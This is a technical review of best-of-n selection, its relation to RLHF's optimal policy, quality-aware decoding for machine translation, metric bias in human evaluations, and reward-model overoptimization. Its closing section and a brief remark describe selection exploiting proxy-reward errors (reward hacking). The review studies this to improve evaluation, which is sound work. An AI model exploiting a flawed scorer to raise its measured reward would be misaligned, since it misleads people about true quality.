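If every output is very improbable, the rank $u$ of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio under the new distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

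The win rate is the probability that the selected output scores higher than one fresh draw from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with a tie counting as half a win. Best-of-n and the fresh draw together use $n+1$ independent draws, and by symmetry each is equally likely to be the best. The fresh draw therefore wins with probability $1/(n+1)$, and best-of-n wins with probability $n/(n+1)$.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate against one draw | Outputs that become more probable |
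|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | top 37% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | top 17% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 0.99 | top 4% |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound on the win rate. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability $1/2^n$, so once $n is large, further samples change almost nothing. The KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$. The win rate levels off at 0.75, because the original model also produces the better output half the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

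Ties lower best-of-n's win rate only when at least three draws share the top score. If $k \ge 2$ of the $n+1$ draws share it, the opponent is among them with probability $k/(n+1)$ and then gets half a win, so best-of-n's win rate is $1 - k/(2(n+1))$. This equals $n/(n+1)$, the rate without ties, when $k = 2$ and is lower for larger $k$.

How far the formula exceeds the true KL divergence depends on how often outputs repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $\delta$ at one in a million and $n = 16$, that limit is about 0.0005 nats. The gap can be much larger for short factual answers. When a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 samples.

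*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to reward models that give several outputs the same score. The proof uses the data processing inequality, which implies that merging outcomes never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. Because the formula gives an upper bound, published comparisons that relied on it, if anything, overstated how far best-of-n had moved and so made it look slightly worse than it was.

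### What training aims for

The best solution to the RLHF objective is the exponential form that DPO starts from, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. To see why it is the best, write the average reward and the KL penalty for one prompt as a single average and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

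The constant $Z$ doesn't depend on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) uses the same argument for a version with a fixed KL budget instead of a penalty. The solution has the same exponential form, with $\beta$ set so that the model's KL divergence from the reference model equals the budget.

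Sessa and colleagues noticed that best-of-n also solves a problem of this kind. Setting $\beta = 1/(n-1)$ and replacing the reward with $\log p_{\le}(y)$, the logarithm of the output's rank, turns the exponential form into the best-of-n distribution, apart from the correction for repeats. Both methods reweight the same $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, best-of-n by an output's rank and the training optimum by the size of its reward. Because of the logarithm, moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd counts as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so best-of-n works more by avoiding bad outputs than by singling out the best.

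For example, a model might have only three outputs, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 3.

| Distribution | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | KL (nats) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 2.53 |
| Exponential form, 1/β = 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 2.56 |

Best-of-4 returns the worst output only if all four draws produce it, which has probability $0.5^4$, or 0.06. All four draws miss the best output with probability $0.8^4$, or 0.41, so best-of-4 returns the best output with probability 0.59 and the middle one with probability 0.35. The exponential form multiplies the three old probabilities by about 4.1, 16.4 and 66.7, then rescales them to sum to 1. The two methods move almost equally far from the old probabilities and gain almost the same reward. The KL divergence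 of best-of-4 is 0.56 rather than 0.64 because four draws from three outputs always include a repeat.

If the middle reward rises from 2 to 2.9, best-of-4 doesn't change, because the order of the rewards is the same. The exponential form shifts to 0.06, 0.53 and 0.41. The middle output now has the highest probability because its reward is nearly as high as the best one's and the model is more likely to produce it.

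Unlike best-of-4, training concentrates its changes on prompts where the reward model gives outputs very different rewards. Suppose a second prompt has the same three probabilities but rewards of 1, 1.1 and 1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the better of two outputs whose rewards differ by 0.1 only about 52 percent of the time. With the same $\beta$, the exponential form moves just 0.006 nats on this prompt, while best-of-4 again moves 0.56.

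That is an advantage only if the sizes of the rewards are meaningful. Sriraman and Block (2026) doubt that they are in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arguing that if people only ever compare pairs of outputs, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond a ranking of the outputs.

Selection can also weight candidates by the size of their reward. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse soft best-of-n, which picks one of the $n$ candidates at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large $\beta$ it returns a random candidate. As $n$ grows with $\beta$ fixed, the output distribution approaches the exponential form that RLHF targets, so soft best-of-n can approximate it without any training.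 *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) puts the remaining KL divergence at order $1/n$.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

The exponential form has, by construction, the highest mean reward of any distribution at the same KL divergence. Win rate has a different optimum. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived it by observing that an output's chance of beating a random draw is simply its rank. Maximizing the win rate is then the RLHF problem with rank as the reward, and the solution is

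$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,c\,p_{\le}(y)}, \qquad \text{win rate} = \frac{e^c}{e^c-1} - \frac{1}{c}$$

where the constant $c$ sets the KL divergence. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, these formulas give a win rate of 0.804, compared with 0.800 for best-of-4 itself. At that of best-of-16, the two agree to three decimal places. Gui and colleagues accordingly call best-of-n essentially optimal.

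The proof assumes that rewards vary continuously, with no two outputs scoring the same, and that the same reward is used to select outputs and to decide which output wins. The first assumption seems fairly harmless. Beirami and colleagues tried a model with only three outputs, and best-of-n still came close to the best possible win rate at each KL divergence, although the distributions could look quite different.

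The second assumption is much stronger, because a real reward model sometimes ranks outputs differently than people do. Sriraman and Block relax it, proving that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ still achieves an optimal win rate if the learned reward rarely misorders pairs of typical outputs. Too large an $n$, however, can lead to reward hacking.

Near-optimality in win rate also says little about the size of the wins. Suppose that the rewards of a model's outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The exponential form then shifts the whole bell curve upwards by $1/\beta$, at a KL divergence of half the square of the shift. With $\beta$ set to match the KL divergence of best-of-n, the two compare as follows:

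| Samples (n) | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, exponential form | Gain in mean reward, best-of-n | Gain in mean reward, exponential form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 128 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.59 | 2.78 |

Best-of-n wins slightly more often, but the exponential form gains 7 to 10 percent more reward. Comparing only win rates will therefore tend to favour selection slightly, while comparing mean reward will tend to favour training if it reaches its optimum.

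In this example, the exponential form also attains a general upper bound on the gain in mean reward. Mroueh proves that if the reward under the reference policy has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, neither selection nor training can raise the mean reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Doubling this bound requires four times the KL divergence.

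Yang and colleagues prove that the two distributions themselves converge as outputs get longer, in the sense that the KL divergence between them per token goes to zero. The proof assumes that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens, which is far from realistic. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum over short stretches of text.

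Both proofs let $n$ grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, an output of 100 tokens would need about 22,000 samples, so the theorems assume far more samples than anyone uses for long texts. The numerical checks by Yang and colleagues are perhaps more reassuring. With randomly generated probabilities and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the total KL divergence between the two distributions stayed below 0.01 for every $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it could be larger but stayed under 0.5.

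Balasundaram and Rameshwar also showed that, for a single choice among outputs, the match is exact only when the reward equals a constant plus $\beta(n-1)\log p_{\le}(y)$. The reward then measures the logarithm of rank, so the two kinds of weighting coincide. There is no reason to expect real reward models to meet this condition, so the match will normally be approximate.

At the same KL divergence, the exponential form's mean reward is at least as high as best-of-n's, yet Yang and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n did better than models trained with reinforcement learning. Those models probably fell short of the exponential form. Best-of-n samples from its target exactly, whereas training approximates its target with noisy gradients and a limited number of updates.

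### What selection cannot reach

Any selection method, including MBR decoding, can return only outputs in its pool of candidates. With $n$ candidates, its chance of returning a given output is therefore at most $n$ times that output's probability in a single draw. If a model produces the correct translation of a rare idiom once in a million samples, selecting from 128 candidates with a perfect scorer will return it at most about once in 7,800 attempts. Making success likely would take about a million samples.

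The same argument limits the KL divergence of any such method to $\log n$. Each doubling of $n$ adds at most about 0.7 nats, and best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to reach a KL divergence of 10 nats. Sriraman and Block note that, for the same reason, $n$ must be very large when the reference policy gives good outputs much less probability than the target model does.

Training has no such limit. The exponential form can make an output thousands of times more probable, and a model that has learned this shift still needs only one sample per prompt. Because the form multiplies the old probability, an output that started at zero stays at zero. Training on text from other sources, such as the GPT-4 translations that Xu and colleagues used for CPO, can overcome this restriction too.

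Training can also proceed in stages. Sessa and colleagues point out that taking the best of $n$ samples from a best-of-$n$ distribution is the same as taking the best of $n^2$ from the original model. If each round of training copied best-of-2 perfectly, 20 rounds would match the best of about a million samples. Real rounds are less effective for very rare outputs. In the first round, the one-in-a-million translation would appear in only about two of every million selected examples, so the model would have to approach it by generalizing from similar but more common outputs.

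*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated best-of-n converges. The end result contains only the top-scoring outputs unless each round mixes some of the reference policy back in.

Training also affects more than the outputs it targets. In theory, the best distribution can be found separately for each prompt, but Beirami and colleagues note that in practice one can only optimize an average over a collection of prompts. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing them also changes its behaviour on inputs outside that collection. Sessa and colleagues list forgetting earlier knowledge among the known problems of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Selection leaves the weights unchanged, so a system can rerank its translations without affecting how the model handles other tasks.

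Training can also change other properties of the targeted outputs. In a dialogue task, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-8 reached a high win rate with little change in average response length. Most of the trained models changed length more for a comparable win rate. The exception was a model that Gui and colleagues had trained to imitate best-of-n.

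## Do human judges see the gains that the selection metric reports?

Best-of-n comes close to the highest possible win rate only if the same reward is used to select outputs and to judge them. In translation, people are the final judges, and their ratings of selected translations are mixed. Selecting with a single metric sometimes improved quality in experiments from 2022, but generally didn't in a 2024 experiment with a stronger model. Selecting with a varied set of metrics has worked better.

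### The evidence from 2022

In 2022, nine professional translators used MQM to compare MBR decoding with beam search for English–German and German–English. Both methods used a conventional translation model with 375 million parameters, and MBR decoding chose among 1,000 ancestral samples per sentence. With BLEURT as the utility metric, MBR decoding lowered the mean error score for English–German from 2.03 to 1.66. It also reduced major errors from words that didn't suit the context from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. For German–English, beam search already scored 0.35, and the drop to 0.27 was not statistically significant.

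BLEU moved in the opposite direction for English–German, falling from 34.3 to 25.4, because BLEURT had selected translations whose wording differed from the reference. A drop in a lexical metric is therefore weak evidence that selection made the outputs worse.

The gain depended on the quality of the pool. On a separate scale from 0 to 6, MBR decoding with BLEURT raised the English–German rating from 4.47 to 4.67 with this model, but lowered it from 4.31 to 3.55 with a model a quarter of the size. QE reranking of the larger model's samples also did worse than beam search, scoring 4.05 with one version of COMET-QE and 3.44 with a newer one. Some of the reranked translations had nothing to do with the source. In MBR decoding, such a translation scores badly against the rest of the pool, but QE reranking doesn't compare the candidates with each other.

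In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes and colleagues compared four selection methods with beam search. They used large models that had won a WMT competition in 2019 and small models trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs. Annotators rated the translations from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). An asterisk marks a significant improvement over beam search.

| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
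|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE reranking | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

COMET scores were higher than with beam search in all 16 comparisons. Human ratings matched this pattern least for COMET-QE reranking, which lowered them on every dataset. The tuned reranker, which combines several scores, received higher human ratings than COMET-QE alone on every dataset. No method significantly improved human ratings for the large English–German model, which had the highest baseline rating.

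A second study used MQM annotations of the large models' output and found the same weakness. For English–Russian, COMET-QE reranking increased critical errors from 49 to 80, while tuned reranking reduced them to 45. For English–German, MBR decoding with COMET produced 161 major errors, compared with 139 for beam search.

### A test with a stronger model

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied the same question with a large language model. They drew 128 candidates per segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro by epsilon sampling, selected among them with 17 metrics and many combinations of them, and used greedy decoding as the baseline.

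The human evaluation covered 400 segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese into English, and English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili. The same rater annotated every version of a given segment with MQM, so differences in strictness between raters could not favour one method. The metric scores in the table are averages over 14 language pairs, including these six. Lower is better in every column except XCOMET.

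| Method | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | Human MQM score | Accuracy errors within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 1.59 | 0.98 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| MetricX-QE filter, then MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.6 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| Average rank over many metrics | 1.09 | 85.2 | 1.27 | 0.70 |

MBR decoding with MetricX more than halved the MetricX error score, but human raters saw no improvement. Their overall scores of 1.52 and 1.59 did not differ significantly, so the result doesn't establish harm either. However, the raters' error score for Chinese–English rose significantly, from 2.56 to 3.15, and they rated QE reranking with MetricX-QE significantly worse than greedy decoding overall.

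A metric overrates the outputs that it selected, and similar metrics overrate them too. Kovacs and colleagues call this metric bias. None of the selections in the table used XCOMET-XXL, yet it also scored all of them above greedy decoding. It scored MBR with MetricX slightly higher than the average-rank method, although the raters found the average-rank method clearly better.

That last method is an ensemble. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates, and the candidate with the best average rank is selected, so the metrics don't need a common scale. The version in the table used metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including lexical ones. Dropping the lexical metrics changed the human score only from 1.27 to 1.28.

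The variety of metrics in an ensemble seems to matter more than their number. Combining MetricX with its close relative MetricX-QE left the score at 1.53, no better than greedy decoding. A two-step ensemble that needs less compute also scored 1.27. It kept the 32 candidates that two QE metrics ranked highest, then ran MBR decoding with several learned metrics. The gains varied by language. With the average-rank ensemble, the score fell from 1.03 to 0.75 for Swahili and from 1.74 to 1.31 for Malayalam, but only from 2.56 to 2.49 for Chinese–English.

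### How fluent but inaccurate translations win

MBR decoding with MetricX reduced some types of error, but it increased accuracy errors by more. Errors in style, terminology and local conventions fell from 0.43 points to 0.30 and fluency errors barely changed, while accuracy errors rose from 0.80 to 0.98. In Chinese–English, fluency errors fell from 0.42 to 0.28, while accuracy errors rose from 1.72 to 2.57.

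In one Chinese source sentence, a customer recounts phoning to ask whether an order had shipped. The seller answered "not yet" and said it could go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this correctly, if a little stiffly. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL selected a smoother translation that said the seller didn't have the item in stock. The rater gave that translation 10 penalty points for accuracy errors. MetricX scored it better than the greedy translation (0.26 against 0.66, lower being better), but CometKiwi, a QE metric, and COMET-22 both scored it worse, so the ensembles did not select it.

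When MetricX is used for MBR decoding, it doesn't use the source text, so a fluent translation with invented content can be selected if many samples share that content. Kovacs and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation for the accuracy errors. It can't be the full explanation, because MetricX-QE does use the source, and its selections contained even more accuracy errors.

A more general cause is that selection looks for high scores, and a score can be high by mistake. Write a candidate's score as its true quality plus an error, $s = q + e$, with both measured from the pool's average. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected quality of a candidate that scores $s$ is

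$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; s$$

The rest of the score is error. The error categories suggest that the metric is more sensitive to awkward phrasing than to wrong facts. If so, many of the errors that selection exploits will be high scores for fluent sentences with the wrong meaning.

### Why a different metric doesn't settle the matter

The common remedy is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. Suppose the second metric gives $s' = q + e'$. Its expected score for the same candidate is

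$$\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(e,e')}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; s$$

The second metric measures the true gain correctly only if the two metrics' errors are uncorrelated. That is unlikely for learned metrics, which often have similar architectures and share training data, much of it human ratings from past WMT competitions. The next table shows the expected gains over an average candidate when a metric picks the best of 128, assuming that both metrics' errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

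| Spread of true quality in the pool | Gain on the selecting metric | Gain on the second metric | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The second row could describe a stronger translation model, whose candidates are all fairly good. The true gain is two-thirds smaller than in the first row, but the selecting metric's gain is only about a fifth smaller. The usual baseline is greedy decoding, which tends to produce a better translation than a random sample. A true gain of 0.6 over an average candidate could therefore leave the selected translation no better than the greedy one, or worse, while both metrics show an improvement.

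The same arithmetic explains why ensembles of metrics help, and why they help less when the metrics are related. In the second row, averaging five metrics whose errors have pairwise correlations of 0.5 would raise the true gain from 0.6 to 0.7, or to 1.0 if the errors were uncorrelated.

Translation data show this kind of distortion sentence by sentence. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it metric interference when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when the metric picks among outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it shapes the model's weights through training-data filtering or preference fine-tuning.

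To isolate the effect of MBR decoding, one study compared it with an improvement that involved no metric, switching to a larger model. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter version of the translation model Tower-v2 with the 70-billion-parameter version moved COMET and chrF in the same direction for more than 70 percent of English–Chinese sentences. Keeping the smaller model but switching from greedy decoding to MBR decoding with COMET raised COMET and lowered chrF for about a third of the sentences. Among sentences whose chrF score didn't change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. MBR decoding with BLEURT inflated COMET scores similarly, but less.

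Disagreement with chrF is weak evidence on its own, because BLEU scores were so misleading about MBR decoding in 2022. But Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT's 2024 competition. A version of Tower-v2 that used MBR decoding with COMET had ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

The same problem occurs when the selection metric is an LLM judge. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge model Prometheus 2 as the utility metric in MBR decoding for Chinese–English translation, the output's Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but its COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

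Interference may be milder when the metric is used to filter training data. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from 10 million with a QE metric. Each metric again gave higher scores to models whose training data had been selected with that metric, but in most cases filtered data beat a random sample on both lexical and learned metrics. They did not test preference fine-tuning. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that it might be less prone to metric bias than selection, but warn that it learns from much the same human ratings as the metrics.

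### Why the results of 2022 and 2024 differ

The studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Reranking with a single QE metric already failed to improve human ratings in 2022, and MBR decoding with COMET did not improve the best model that Fernandes and colleagues tested. The difference left to explain is that MBR decoding with one learned metric helped in several of the older experiments but generally didn't with Gemini.

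Kovacs and colleagues favor the explanation that translation models have improved. Gemini's greedy translations had fewer errors than the human references overall, and very few fluency errors. If earlier gains came largely from better fluency and style, there was little left to gain, and it no longer made up for the loss of accuracy. The shrinking true gain in the model above is consistent with this explanation. So are the ratings from Fernandes and colleagues, which improved significantly on the three datasets with lower baselines. A direct test would compare a weak and a strong model using the same metric, sampling method and raters, and none of these studies ran one. Weaker models also don't always gain more. The small model from 2022 got worse with MBR decoding, because if a model is too weak, its pool is too poor to select from.

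Kovacs and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar text was the cause, since the metrics' training data included little that resembled speech transcripts or social media posts. They found no clear effect of domain. For English–German, MBR decoding with MetricX did worst on news, where the error score rose from 1.95 to 3.47, and slightly better than greedy decoding on social media posts (1.17 against 1.29). These figures are noisy because the 400 segments were spread over four domains, but they count against the hypothesis.

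The choice of metric has been only partly tested. No rater in 2024 saw translations selected with BLEURT, which produced the clearest success in 2022. Kovacs and colleagues instead computed how well each metric's scores against the 128 pseudo-references correlated with existing human ratings. BLEURT's correlations were about as high as MetricX's, better in three language pairs and worse in three. For English–German, the pair in which BLEURT had succeeded, its correlation was higher (0.13 against 0.09). Both figures are very low, and they cover only candidates that some method had selected, as Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge.

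COMET-22 allows a more direct comparison because it resembles the metrics of 2022 and raters saw its selections in two language pairs. MBR decoding with COMET-22 scored 2.07 for English–German and 2.65 for Chinese–English, compared with 2.22 and 2.56 for greedy decoding. Neither difference is significant. The older type of metric was therefore probably less harmful than XCOMET-XXL, which scored 2.74 and 3.04, but it brought no clear gain.

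The baseline also changed, from beam search to greedy decoding, and so did the sampling method and the number of candidates. None of these studies separates the effects of these changes. The change of baseline is unlikely to explain the different results, because beam search is usually at least as good as greedy decoding in conventional translation models, so the older experiments used a baseline that was, if anything, harder to beat.

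### Correcting the evaluation

If the selecting metric's scores are inflated, one could try to estimate what they would have been without the inflation. Pombal and colleagues do this with a method called MINTADJUST. It takes translations from a system that didn't use the metric for selection, and trains a regression model to predict the metric's score for each translation from the scores of several other metrics:

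$$\hat{s}_{\mathrm{COMET}} = f(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_K)$$

The evaluator then replaces the real COMET scores with the predicted ones for any system that did select with COMET. A translation with a very high COMET score but ordinary scores on other metrics therefore gets an ordinary score. The method needs no human ratings, but the evaluator has to know which metric the system used for selection. Scores on the other metrics are also somewhat inflated, so the method reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

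Pombal and colleagues tested this on the 2024 competition, using every pair of systems that included the one with MBR decoding. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, equals 1 when a metric ranks each pair with the same statistical confidence as the human ratings. The adjustment raised COMET's accuracy from 0.8277 to 0.8278 across all these pairs, and from 0.678 to 0.685 in comparisons with other strong systems, where it matters most.

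These gains are very small. Training the regression on all the other systems and using only reference-based metrics raised accuracy over all pairs to 0.866, but this was the best of many variants tried on the same test data. The comparison is perhaps more useful as a test of the usual advice to switch metrics, since switching from COMET to MetricX, XCOMET or CometKiwi gave no improvement (0.820 to 0.822).

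### Correcting the selection

Other work tries to make the selection itself less biased. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, treat the table of utilities that MBR decoding computes as a signal with noise in it. Let $M$ be the matrix with one row per candidate and one column per pseudo-reference, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the variation they explain:

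$$M = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat{M} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern gives every candidate a strength $u_i$ and every pseudo-reference $v_i$. The method keeps only the first one to three patterns and chooses the candidate with the highest average in $\hat{M}$. With COMET as the utility metric, the first pattern alone accounted for about 77 percent of the variation.

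If $V_k$ is the matrix whose columns are $v_1,\dots,v_k$, then $\hat{M} = M V_k V_k^{\top}$, so each candidate's new average is a weighted sum of its original utilities. SVD therefore amounts to weighted MBR decoding, with less weight on pseudo-references whose scores don't follow the common pattern. This can remove erratic errors, but if the metric overrates a candidate against every pseudo-reference, that error is part of a simple pattern and the method may well keep it.

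Soetedjo and colleagues tested the method on English–German with a translation model of 418 million parameters and 256 candidates. With BLEURT as the utility metric and one pattern kept, BLEURT fell from 61.1 to 60.1, while BLEU rose from 21.8 to 22.3 and COMET from 77.2 to 77.3. A reduction in metric bias should produce this result, though the gains are small. With COMET as the utility metric and two patterns kept, COMET and the other learned metrics all rose slightly, which looks more like a better estimate of utility than a reduction in bias. The method didn't help with BLEU as the utility metric and gave unstable results with chrF. The study used no human raters, so we don't know whether anyone would notice the difference.

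Another approach is to replace the scorer. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* selects translations by round-robin voting, which compares the candidates with one another, and reports a much higher correlation with human judgements than standard quality-aware decoding. This is encouraging because the problem arises mainly from scorers agreeing weakly with people on similar candidates. But a scorer that agrees better with people on average can still overrate some candidates, which selection then picks.

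### What a trustworthy evaluation requires

People need to rate the selected translations directly, because a metric's record on ordinary translations is weak evidence of how accurate it will be on outputs chosen for their high scores. Among the selected and greedy translations that raters saw in 2024, the rank correlation between MetricX and human scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.25 across language pairs. Raters should also score accuracy and fluency separately, because a single total can hide a gain in one that comes at the expense of the other.

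The sample must be large enough to detect the differences being tested. On 400 English–German segments, one ensemble lowered the error score from 2.22 to 1.83, but this improvement was not statistically significant, while another ensemble's reduction to 1.69 was. A study of that size can therefore miss an improvement of about a sixth. Having one rater score every version of a segment helps, but Kovacs and colleagues could afford only one rating per translation and note that several would be better.

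The baseline should come from the same model, decoded as well as possible without the metric. If researchers try many ensembles, they should choose among them using separate data, as Kovacs and colleagues did, before showing any outputs to raters.

Where human ratings are too expensive, developers can at least state which metrics they used for selection. Pombal and colleagues suggest that competition organizers reserve some metrics for development and others for evaluation, but their own results show that correlations between metrics would undermine this split. Kovacs and colleagues propose training new metrics on human ratings of selected outputs, but doubt that such a metric would work for other translation models or selection methods. Both ideas require human-rated translations whose selection metric is known, and few such datasets exist.

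## When do more candidates make the chosen output worse, and what prevents it?

The human ratings from 2024 covered translations selected from 128 candidates, so they don't show whether a smaller pool would have done better. In experiments on instruction following and school mathematics that varied the number of candidates, smaller pools often did better. As the pool grows, the true quality of the selected output rises, peaks and then falls, while its proxy reward keeps rising.

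A small flaw in the scorer is enough to cause this. Suppose that a scorer rates 99 percent of a model's outputs exactly right, and that their true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1 percent are worthless, with a true quality of 0, but the scorer gives them the top score of 1. Best-of-n returns a worthless output whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. Otherwise it returns the best of n sound outputs, which has an average quality of $n/(n+1)$. The expected true quality is therefore

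$$Q(n) = 0.99^{\,n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Samples (n) | Chance that the pool holds a worthless output | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.808 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.918 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.950 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 72% | 0.998 | 0.27 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.000 | 0.08 |

Quality peaks at nine or ten candidates. Up to that point, each new candidate has a good chance of improving on the best one so far. That benefit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of candidates, while each new candidate still has a 1 percent chance of being worthless.

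This scorer orders 98 percent of random pairs of ordinary outputs correctly, while MetricX-25 agreed with human raters on 55 to 69 percent of segment pairs. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how large a pool a scorer can handle.

### The first systematic measurement

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a model is optimized more strongly against a proxy reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and its scores counted as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90 percent of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2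 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

They described the results in terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence from the usual formula. These curves fitted the gain in gold reward well:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

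The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much true reward the first steps add, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

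The best-of-n gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the gain peaked at 20 samples, it would reach zero at about 10,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain reaches zero at $e$ times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, so it declines more gradually.

If a proxy's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, as in the earlier model of translation metrics, a higher score always implies higher expected quality, though less than the score suggests. True quality would then flatten but never fall, so the falling part of the curve suggests a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true once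 answers get very long.

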